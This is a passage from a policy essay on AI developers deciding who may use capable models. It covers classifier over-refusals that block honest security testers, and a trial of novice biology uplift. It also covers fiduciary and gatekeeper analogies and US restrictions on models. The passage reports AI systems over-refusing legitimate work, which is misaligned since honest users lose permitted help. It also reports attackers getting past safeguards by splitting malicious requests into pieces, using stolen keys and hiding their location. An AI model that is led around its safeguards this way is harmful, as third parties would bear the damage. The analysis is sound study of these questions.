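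Filters can also get worse for honest users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says a new classifier (a filter that sorts requests automatically) flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. Its filter made fewer mistakes than the one Fable 5 had at launch, but triggered more often than the one on Opus 5.

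Security specialists have complained about these restrictions. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO, a trade publication, that Fable 5 switched him to an older model for routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic says that such switches happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate could still be much higher for security specialists, because most chatbot users never ask about security. In the invented example, the 1% of honest users whom the safeguard blocks could include nearly every tester on the service.

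Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that in OpenAI's August 2026 tests, only the model reserved for Daybreak Red responded to most requests for advanced security work, such as getting past a login check. That model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5%, and the version without the outer filters, available to members of Daybreak Blue, responded to 2%.

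Passing the check for Blue therefore made almost no difference to this kind of request, presumably because the model's own training made it refuse once the filters were gone. Blue may still have helped with defensive jobs, which this test didn't cover, and OpenAI has since replaced these models. But the assumption that verification clears 80% of wrongly blocked users looks optimistic for testers who work alone and can normally join only Blue.

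Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make any reduction in refusals sound large. A better measure would use a sample of real requests from defenders, with someone other than the developer deciding which were legitimate.

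### Attackers who got through

Measuring how many dangerous users a safeguard misses is even harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an attacker in Iran built tools for spying on people in his own country. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards did less well when he split the work into smaller pieces. So a catch rate measured on blunt requests, like the 95% in the example, may be a poor predictor of how often a safeguard catches patient attackers.

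Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. The safeguards and access checks may have kept attackers away, but some attackers may also have gone unnoticed. Others may not have needed a stronger model, since the attackers Anthropic caught did serious damage with its weaker models. One group used them to steal more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. Outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's report how much each explanation contributes.

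Some of these attackers would also have been hard for a verification programme to screen out. One said he had earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he was also extorting. A record of paid bounties is normally good evidence that someone does honest security work. Another attacker used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the activity would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Verification should stop many criminals who have no credentials, but it is weaker against those who earn or steal them.

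### Biologists who hid where they were

Anthropic's report also covers five cases in which people doing biological research got around the company's limits on who may use its models, mostly by hiding which country they were in. Some also hid who they worked for or what they were studying.

In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that might help with a vaccine or might make the virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to its models. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The service had also started using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

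In another case from May, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude but could use only some of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the models mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and planning. If that is right, the filters reduced the help the researcher got but didn't stop the research.

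The filter mostly allowed the other three cases. In one, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a grant application for research on relatives of smallpox, and the filter let it through because the project aimed to weaken a virus. The other two concerned venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. Anthropic says its filter let most of that work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Under the company's definitions, these cases may not count as misses, just as the tester's blocked request doesn't count as a false positive.

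Nobody has shown publicly that any of these researchers wanted a weapon, and Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. It banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for evading its regional limits, which is easier to establish than intent. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that the company didn't name the researchers or institutions, so outsiders can't easily investigate them. It is unclear how much the competitor's model helped, and Anthropic can't know how many similar users it failed to notice.

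Sometimes users may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Someone in that position could truthfully answer every question about her purpose and still be helping to build a weapon.

Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. It runs such a programme, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the toxin cases do show that a filter can detect little about a user's intent. Verification is also difficult, because the people most able to misuse a biology model often have excellent credentials. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and might well pass a check of identity and employment. If a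 developer excluded whole countries, it would turn away many honest researchers, because most of the 35 projects appeared to be civilian science.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Stopping a malicious user from using an AI model prevents harm only if the model would have let them do more than they could with the tools they already had. This added ability is called uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure uplift in a real laboratory.

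Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had internet access but no AI. Nobody taught either group the procedures, and the models ran without their safety classifiers.

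In the study by Hong and colleagues, four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task even when they didn't finish. Pooling all the tasks, the study estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Even so, the AI group rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

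The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. But so few people in either group finished that it is only weak evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

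The trial can't settle the question for current models, which are more than a year newer. In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Fable 5, said the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. Hong and colleagues found that strong scores on biology tests can overstate how much a model helps a novice at a laboratory bench, so Anthropic's claim should be tested in a similar trial with newer models. But they also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

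The trial doesn't cover trained people either. The researchers in Anthropic's biology cases already had expertise and often a laboratory, and an expert can spot a wrong answer that would mislead a student. A model might help such people little because they already know so much, or a great deal because they can act on its answers. The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

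A small uplift can still matter if the harm is large enough. If the uplift is about 1.4, a restriction on biology would prevent some of the rare successes but not others. Thousands of refusals could be worth it to reduce the risk of an epidemic, but would be hard to defend for a flaw in a shop's website.

### How long a restriction lasts

Someone a developer turns away can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. To measure the gap, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes the best open-weight model, finds the earlier closed model with a similar score, and counts the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

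The shorter estimate comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an October update from a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The October figure is no evidence that the gap has kept shrinking since July, although the two groups use different tests. Across AI capabilities generally, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

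The real gap may be longer than six months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. If the same is true of tests of hacking skill, the gap could be nearly a year.

A gap measured in months is also a poor measure of how much more the newest closed models can do. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both institutes later tested Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models on offensive tasks,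 according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the usual gap held, models as strong as Mythos Preview would be available to download by about the end of 2026, but it could take longer.

When such models arrive, their safeguards are unlikely to slow an attacker much. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits, and AISI easily got past the occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. Cost won't be much of an obstacle either. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

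In the invented example, half of the malicious users who were stopped found a substitute. That share would probably start lower, just after a developer releases a model with a new ability, and rise as competitors and open-weight models catch up. If it reached 90%, each misuse averted would cost about 2,340 wrongful refusals instead of 468. Developers therefore have good reason to loosen a restriction once other models offer the same ability without one. (The cost of each refusal would fall too, because honest users could also switch.)

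AISI describes the gap as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare, and notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences. Anthropic also intended Project Glasswing to give defenders time to prepare. But six months of restriction gives a small company no head start if its freelance tester is locked out of the model for those months too. A false refusal in security work therefore does more harm than the lost time in the example.

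These measurements of hacking ability don't show how long a restriction on biology would last, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. A six-month delay would probably also help less in biology. A company can send out a software patch in a day, but a new vaccine usually takes far longer to develop and test, and then people have to take it. Firms that make DNA to order could still use the delay to improve how they screen customers and orders, since a person with a capable open-weight model would also need materials and a laboratory.

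## Where AI developers differ from trusted professionals

Doctors refuse to prescribe some drugs, lawyers refuse to draft some contracts, and most people accept this. OpenAI and Anthropic now refuse requests too, so it is tempting to think of them as professionals of the same kind. Written out as an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. Society lets doctors and lawyers control access to dangerous means, even when a competent adult wants them.
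2. It does so because they understand the dangers better than the people who come to them.
3. AI developers understand the dangers of their models at least as well.
4. So society should let developers control access to their models.

An AI developer needs this argument to claim that its refusals deserve the same trust as a doctor's, so that nobody else has to check them. Companies can mostly choose whom they sell to, so a developer can usually turn away a customer without this argument.

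Knowing more about a product isn't enough to qualify someone to control access to it. Purdue Pharma's scientists presumably knew more about OxyContin than most family doctors did, but few people would have wanted them to write the prescriptions. Patients also trust a doctor because she normally knows them, owes them loyalty, has to answer for her mistakes, and has no stake in the drug.

### Making, selling and rationing the same product

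An AI developer makes the model, sells it and decides who gets it, whereas an American doctor normally doesn't make or sell the drugs she prescribes. Some cancer doctors earn a margin on drugs they infuse in their own clinics, but people generally regard such exceptions as a problem.

This conflict of interest can lead a developer to approve a customer it should have refused, because it wants the revenue, or to refuse one for a bad reason. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell security tools, so a security firm that applies to either may be asking a competitor for permission to compete. An applicant can't easily find out whether the rivalry affected the decision.

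The developer can reply that refusing a customer costs it money, so its refusals are probably sincere. This argument is fairly convincing unless the customer is a rival. But it gives no reason to trust the developer's approvals, and a wrong approval can give an attacker access.

Drug companies have the same conflict, but other people and organisations can check them. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, lists ethics committees, safety boards, outside auditors, pharmacists and doctors, among others. Many of them can lose a licence or face prosecution for their own part in a failure. The essay found that most had no established counterpart in AI. Outside testing has grown, and bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute now examine new models. But outsiders have gained much less control over who gets access, and Anthropic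 still decides most applications alone.

According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026), the law requires fiduciaries, people such as trustees who have a legal duty to act loyally in someone else's interest, to eliminate a conflict of interest if they can. If they can't, they must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect their judgement, and if that is also impossible, they must stop the activity. A developer can't eliminate its interest in selling its own model, but it could try to neutralise that interest by separating the staff who review applications from the sales team and letting outsiders audit the reviewers' decisions.

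Lange mainly has in mind chatbots that companies tune to keep people talking. He thinks the conflict of interest is hard to neutralise there, because the company's measure of engagement is closely tied to what it trains the model to do. It looks easier to neutralise in access decisions, because a reviewer can work without a sales target and an auditor can read the reviewer's files.

### Knowing the person who asks

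An AI developer mostly sees a user's text and account details, whereas a doctor can examine her patient and a lawyer may spend weeks learning what her client plans to do.

That could change as people hand more tasks to AI agents. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) points out that agents may ask for health records, bank details and old messages, and can infer things the user never disclosed, such as cognitive decline. An agent that orders a patient's blood pressure tablets and books his appointments might have records of his last kidney test, his other prescriptions and his early refill requests. It could have more information about him than a doctor who sees him for ten minutes twice a year.

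The developer's best reply is that it will soon know its users well. This is plausible for patients, though they would have to give a company a great deal of private information. Knowing the user helps much less with the freelance security tester, because her own records can't establish that her client agreed to the test. The developer could check with the client, much as a pharmacist phones a prescriber, but it would need staff to do this. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay from the law firm ZwillGen, describes a hypothetical human adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 accounts managed by an AI. Such an adviser can exercise almost no judgement about any single account, and a small team reviewing applications from all over the world could end up in much the same position.

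### Loyalty and confidentiality

ZwillGen distinguishes a professional's duty of care from her duty of loyalty. Care is about whether she did the work well, and loyalty is about whether she did it for the right reasons. An accuracy test can measure something like care, but it reveals little about loyalty. According to ZwillGen, a developer has no inherent fiduciary duty to its model's end users, though a hospital or law firm that deploys the model does.

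Suppose a patient asks a chatbot where to refill his prescription, and it recommends a pharmacy that pays the developer a commission and charges him $15 more. He gets the right tablets and nothing has malfunctioned, so he would struggle to argue that the product is defective. But a doctor who secretly took a fee for the same recommendation would have betrayed his trust.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds two further sources of disloyalty. A business can give the model secret instructions that conflict with the user's, and a developer can impose its own idea of what is harmless. The paper proposes training agents to be loyal to the user except when an action would break the law. Under that rule the tester should get her exploit code, since testing a website with its owner's permission is normally legal. But even a loyal system would need a way to check that she has permission.

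An AI developer's promises of confidentiality come largely from its own terms, whereas a lawyer is bound by rules she can't rewrite. Balkin (2014) noted in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* that online companies may reserve the right to change such terms, including the privacy provisions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that agents may use confidential information for purposes the user never requested, such as personalised marketing or training new models.

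Developers can fairly argue that they need to keep some prompts to catch attackers. That is a good reason to keep a request for exploit code for a month, but not a question about blood pressure tablets. A law could let them keep data to detect misuse and forbid any other use.

### Answering for mistakes

Patients can sue doctors for prescribing recklessly or for carelessly withholding a treatment they needed, so doctors have a reason to avoid both mistakes. No professional board licenses the people who review applications for Mythos. If they wrongly refused the tester and she lost her contract, she would have great difficulty recovering the money.

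Contracts also limit what an injured person can recover. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how technology companies disclaim liability in their terms and make users responsible for supervising products they can't understand. Courts rarely strike down these clauses if the company drafted them carefully, so the injured person may have to pay for the harm.

Developers could reply that product liability takes the place of malpractice liability. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues for treating AI roughly as the law treats drugs, with a safety review before sale and lawsuits afterwards. Lawsuits expose hidden risks, and the threat of them gives a company a reason to keep testing its product. But Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly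 understood risks, because their findings could be used against them.

Both effects seem plausible, and the balance probably depends on what else the law requires. A drug company can't avoid looking for harm, because the FDA demands trial data before approval and updated warnings afterwards. A developer with no such duties can more easily stay ignorant. Lange would impose a duty to know. If a developer could have detected a pattern of harm and didn't look, it would be in breach even if it couldn't have prevented the harm.

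Sharkey notes that courts have mostly spared professionals such as doctors from strict liability, under which a seller pays for a defect however careful it was. Because their work depends on judgement, professionals are liable only if they were careless or did harm deliberately. A developer that wants its judgement respected like a doctor's should at least accept a doctor's liability for carelessness, and not use its terms of service to escape it.

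### A second opinion and a right of appeal

A patient whose doctor won't prescribe a drug can ask another doctor to prescribe the same one, but if Anthropic turns the tester away, OpenAI can offer her only a different model under different rules, and few other companies have anything comparable.

For the patient, though, AI makes second opinions easier to get. He can ask another chatbot in seconds, whereas another doctor might take weeks to see him.

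When a request could hurt strangers, the option of a second opinion also lets a user get around the first refusal. Some patients collected opioids from several doctors until states built shared prescription databases. Developers could likewise share lists of users they had banned for serious misuse. This might have slowed the service that gave life scientists covert access to Claude and to a competitor's model. But an honest tester who was listed by mistake could lose access to every developer's models at once, so a way to appeal becomes more important as developers cooperate more closely.

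A doctor can usually explain a refusal in person, and a patient who thinks the doctor acted improperly can complain to a licensing board. A tester whom Anthropic rejects can only ask Anthropic to look again. Developers have a decent reason not to reveal the signals they use to detect fraud, because a criminal could learn what to forge. But that reason doesn't justify withholding from an applicant the fact that nobody could confirm her company had existed for a year.

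Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would require online platforms to open their services to authorised AI agents on fair terms, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Denials of access would go to the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and be subject to administrative review. If a shopping agent should get outside review when a platform denies it access, a person who is refused a model their livelihood depends on has at least as strong a claim to it.

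Lange suggests some less burdensome measures for companies that change a product people rely on. The companies should give advance notice, explain their reasons in terms users can understand, and keep a record that others can review later. These measures would suit a biology lab that could lose access halfway through a project. An exception for emergencies would still let the developer cut off someone who looked dangerous.

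### Whom the refusal protects

A doctor who won't prescribe more tablets is mainly protecting her patient, whereas Anthropic refuses to write exploit code mainly to protect people other than the user. The doctor's loyalty to her patient and knowledge of his body help to justify her refusal, but Anthropic has no comparable loyalty or knowledge to justify its own.

Professionals sometimes protect strangers. A pharmacist must refuse a bogus opioid prescription, and a therapist in California may have to protect someone her patient has seriously threatened. Developers can reasonably say they resemble the pharmacist more than the doctor. But legislators and courts set those professionals' duties and the limits on them, whereas developers have largely chosen their own.

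*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* makes a similar point about drug trials, which are good at finding accidental harm but aren't designed to show how somebody might use a drug as a weapon. The essay concludes that AI companies can learn a lot from medicine about side effects but have to look elsewhere for ways to stop deliberate abuse.

Impartiality also matters more than loyalty in a gatekeeper for cyber access. The patient wants somebody on his side, but the tester can accept that Anthropic isn't on hers, provided it applies the same standard to her as to its business partners and large customers. The need for impartiality makes a company's financial interest in the outcome even more awkward.

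### What a developer can see afterwards

A developer can see how people use a hosted model every day and can withdraw access within minutes, whereas a doctor may hear nothing for months after a patient takes his tablets home. The developer can also notice harm that develops too slowly for the user to see. Lange gives the example of a user prone to delusions whose chatbot keeps agreeing with him over many weeks. Each reply may look harmless, but the developer can find the pattern by comparing many conversations.

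Developers can monitor how people use a capability and close their accounts. This gives them an advantage over doctors and supports lighter initial checks when the harm is gradual or reversible. A developer could approve a security tester for routine defensive work on modest evidence and watch for signs that she was attacking someone. It couldn't sensibly do the same for somebody who might release a virus, since closing the account would come too late.

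Lange also warns that a company has to observe people more closely to detect what they themselves can't see, and that this gives it power over them. A doctor who read all her patients' messages would catch more problems, but most patients would probably look for another doctor.

### The learned intermediary test

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker can warn the doctor and leave her to warn the patient. The doctrine assumes three things about the doctor, and a developer satisfies them unevenly:

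- **Expertise.** A developer knows better than most clinicians how its model tends to fail. It may know much less about kidney disease or the computers in a particular hospital.
- **Knowledge of the person.** A developer usually knows too little, for the reasons above.
- **Ability to pass on the warning.** A developer does better than a doctor here, because it can show the warning on the screen at the moment somebody asks.

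The last of these is a reason for the developer to warn users itself, not to act as an intermediary. It would also be odd for a developer to be the intermediary for its own model, since it would be both the company that gives the warning and the expert who receives it.

### Kraakman's conditions

Reinier Kraakman's four conditions for making gatekeepers liable fit developers better than the learned intermediary doctrine does, at least for dangers to strangers:

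1. **Penalties don't deter the wrongdoers well enough.** This is true of many cybercriminals, who often work from abroad, and probably of anyone prepared to start an epidemic. A patient who asks about his own dose isn't committing any misconduct, so the theory gives no reason to police him.
2. **Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to act.** Developers have some reason, because a scandal would hurt them, and they built their verification programmes largely on their own initiative. But strangers would bear most of the harm from an attack, and a competitor with looser rules might win customers.
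3. **Gatekeepers can prevent the misconduct reliably.** They can do this best just after releasing a model that nobody else can match, and much less well once open-weight models catch up.
4. **They can detect it at a reasonable cost.** A developer is in much the same position as an employer faced with forged papers. Honest users also bear much of the cost when it turns them away, so the developer's own accounts will understate it.

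These conditions support a fairly good case for making developers gatekeepers against serious misuse of their newest models, but a poor case for keeping them in that role once attackers can easily go elsewhere. However, Kraakman was writing about legal duties. People can challenge a legally appointed gatekeeper in court for doing the job badly, but it is much harder to challenge one that appointed itself.

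### Whether an operator could be the intermediary

An operator's position is sometimes much closer to a doctor's than the developer's is. A clinic that offers a medication app already employs clinicians, holds the patient's records and owes the patient professional duties. The developer could tell the clinic which kinds of drug interaction its model tends to miss. The clinic's pharmacist could then decide which questions the app may answer for a patient with weak kidneys, and call the patient if something looked wrong.

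That arrangement would work only if the pharmacist had enough time and information to exercise judgement. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, describes the learned intermediary analogy as strained when a clinician can't independently verify a complex AI system, or when proper oversight depends on arrangements she doesn't control. A start-up that puts its own name on a chatbot and employs no clinicians wouldn't qualify as a learned intermediary.

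The developer might also use the operator to avoid liability. Tschider describes how AI companies can use contracts to shift liability to the businesses and people who use their systems, even though these users usually know the least about how the systems work. Tesla, for example, tells drivers in its manual to stay alert and correct the car's mistakes, and at the time she wrote, it had defeated most lawsuits over crashes by blaming the driver. If a model gives a made-up figure for a safe dose and the clinic had no way to discover this, the clinic shouldn't bear the whole loss.

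Sharkey thinks existing law already points towards sharing liability. Makers of components can be liable for defects in the finished product. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, workers sued turbine makers after becoming ill from asbestos parts that others had added to the turbines. The US Supreme Court held that the turbine makers could have a duty to warn. Sharkey explains the decision partly by asking who could most easily have prevented the harm. That would usually be the developer for an invented dose, and the clinic for an overlooked allergy in the patient's file. Lange similarly thinks fiduciary duties fall on whoever controls the relevant decision.

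Operators could do even more for the tester, since nobody in her field currently has a doctor's role. A platform for security testers could hold her signed contract, check with the client that she has permission, and release exploit code only for the website named in the contract. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's current terms largely rule this out. Developers understandably fear losing track of who is using the model. They could address this by approving and auditing a few platforms, as they already do with large customers.

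### Banks, arms exporters and drug makers

A bank may be a better comparison than a doctor for an AI developer that runs a cyber verification programme. Banks also sell a service that criminals want, and US law requires them to verify their customers' identities, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. These checks protect people other than the customer and continue after the customer opens an account.

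Banks often find it cheaper to close the account of a lawful but unusual customer, such as a small money-transfer business, than to investigate the customer properly. An AI developer has a similar incentive to drop a freelance tester, who brings in little revenue and takes as long to check as a large firm. Unlike the developer, a bank must carry out minimum checks set by the state, which sends examiners to see whether it does.

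Like an AI developer, an arms maker has a conflict of interest because it earns more by selling to more people. The usual solution is to let the government decide which sales to allow. An American company generally needs an export licence to sell weapons abroad, and officials can ask who will use them and for what. Government approval is a sensible model for the handful of customers who want AI help with the most dangerous work, but it would be far too slow for millions of people asking about login pages or blood pressure.

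The developer's closest counterpart in the supply chain is a drug maker, which creates the product, knows the test results and profits from every sale. If the comparison holds, the developer should test, label and monitor its model, while a second party approves it and a third matches it to the user. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that 50 to 90% of a drug's research and development costs go on quality and safety, against a few per cent for an AI model. Both figures are rough, and the AI estimate relies on early models and remarks by insiders. The drug figure also includes trials that a company needs anyway to find out whether its product works, so the real gap may be smaller.

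None of the three comparisons fits AI developers completely. The bank comparison fits the checks on users, the arms comparison fits the rarest and most dangerous requests, and the drug comparison fits the testing of the model. In all three industries, the law gives someone other than the seller a large part of the decision.

### Information fiduciaries

Another approach is to leave the company in charge but change what it owes people. Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed in 2014 that the law treat some online companies as information fiduciaries. Under his proposal, an online company could not use people's personal information against them, even if its terms of service allowed it, just as a trustee may not use a family's money against the family.

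Balkin (2015) compared online companies to doctors and lawyers because people depend on both. Doctors and lawyers encourage clients to trust their expertise, and clients can't easily monitor them. Online companies also invite trust while keeping their operations secret. Balkin thought a company's duties should depend on its service and on the kind of trust it encouraged, so Facebook shouldn't owe its users everything a psychotherapist owes a patient. He also thought the government should generally need a warrant, or at least a good reason, to get sensitive information from such a company. That would matter to a tester whose prompts reveal her client's security flaws.

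Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that the idea could do much about companies like Facebook. Khan and Pozen's *Symposium* post, a summary of their article, sets out several objections:

- Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and what helps users will often hurt profits from advertising.
- A doctor gives each patient an individual judgement, while Facebook provides access to a network and doesn't need most of the data it collects to do so.
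- Most users don't know how the company classifies them, so they can't be said to have agreed to the relationship as a patient does.
- A duty of loyalty leaves the company's market dominance alone, and passing one may make legislators think they have dealt with the problem.

*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) answers the first objection by separating the company from its directors. The company would owe the duty to users, and its directors would keep their ordinary duties under company law. That seems legally right, since a trust company also has to serve its clients while earning money for shareholders. But this separation doesn't remove the temptation to cheat users when cheating is profitable and hard to detect.

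The second objection is much weaker against AI than against a social network, because a chatbot asked about someone's tablets gives an individual answer and may need to know about that person's kidneys to answer well. The advertising problem is also smaller if users pay for the service themselves. The last objection remains as strong, because even a perfectly loyal Anthropic would be one of very few companies that decide who may use the strongest models.

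Marks observes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that Balkin's proposal for online platforms never took hold in law, but he thinks the fiduciary thinking behind it was sound. Several people have since tried to adapt it to AI. Lange argues that a developer takes on a fiduciary duty when it designs an assistant that presents itself as acting for users and invites them to rely on it for months. He limits the claim to such extended relationships and says the duties should complement regulation, not replace it. This only partly answers Khan and Pozen's fear of complacency, because legislators may still treat the duties as a replacement.

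Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a narrower rule for developers and deployers of AI agents. It would apply only when an agent acts for a user, and only within the task he gave it. The companies would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- not let it steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that seriously harm the users' interests;
- use the data only for the task unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
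- get his approval before certain high-stakes actions.

They argue that Congress would have to create this duty, because US courts usually recognise an agent's duty of loyalty only if the user directly controls the agent, and the user doesn't control the developer. They also think private lawsuits wouldn't be enough. A man who pays $15 too much for his tablets may never notice, and would be unlikely to sue if he did. Senator Warner's draft takes up part of the idea. It would require agent providers to register with the FTC and forbid agents to benefit the provider to the user's detriment. As of August 2026 it was still a discussion draft.

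These proposals would help the patient considerably but do little for the tester. A fiduciary duty protects only people the developer has accepted as users, and her complaint is that it won't accept her. Doctors, too, can usually decline new patients. Because strangers aren't users either, a duty of loyalty doesn't settle how much risk the developer may impose on them to serve a user.

### Which differences institutions could repair

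Several of these differences exist only because nobody has built the necessary institutions. A statute could forbid developers to use a patient's questions for marketing and stop them from disclaiming liability for carelessness. An outside reviewer could read the tester's contract in confidence and overturn a bad refusal. An approved platform could supply the details of her case that the developer lacks. None of this requires new technology, but it would need funding and would have to be affordable for small customers.

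Another difference is that a developer selling its model has a financial interest in who gets access. Auditors can limit the effect of that interest but can't remove it. A developer's badly chosen filter also fails all its users at once, while a careless doctor fails only her own patients, and other doctors nearby may do better. Competition between developers offers some protection, but leading models are so expensive to build that users will probably never have as many developers to choose from as patients have doctors.

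Even if a developer and its user trust each other, that doesn't mean the strangers whom a cyber attack or an epidemic would hurt have consented to the risk. Better professional standards would make the developer treat its users more fairly, but they wouldn't give it the authority to decide how much risk those strangers should bear.

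## Whether governments or independent bodies should decide instead

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how much risk the public should bear. In 2026 the US government began to act on that claim, although Congress had passed no law for the purpose. Within about six weeks, the government went from asking Anthropic not to add customers to issuing an order that led the company to switch off two models worldwide.

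### From a request to a ban

At the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the White House said no. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, says officials seemed worried that malicious users would gain access to the model's hacking ability. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House's request, but that would have damaged an already poor relationship with the administration. European firms were among those waiting for access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, reports that the European Union was pressing Anthropic to give key European companies access and that Anthropic wanted to agree. Anthropic expanded the programme about a month later.

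On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for models whose hacking ability passes a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold using classified tests. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and choose those partners together with officials. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to a note by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the order's terms, these provisions don't authorise a compulsory licence for releasing AI models.

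Ten days later, the government imposed something close to one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and Business Standard carried its report as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States and even to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

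The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials gave the company only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a new one. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the administration gave no public reasons at the time, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account to judge.

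### Whether the government had the power

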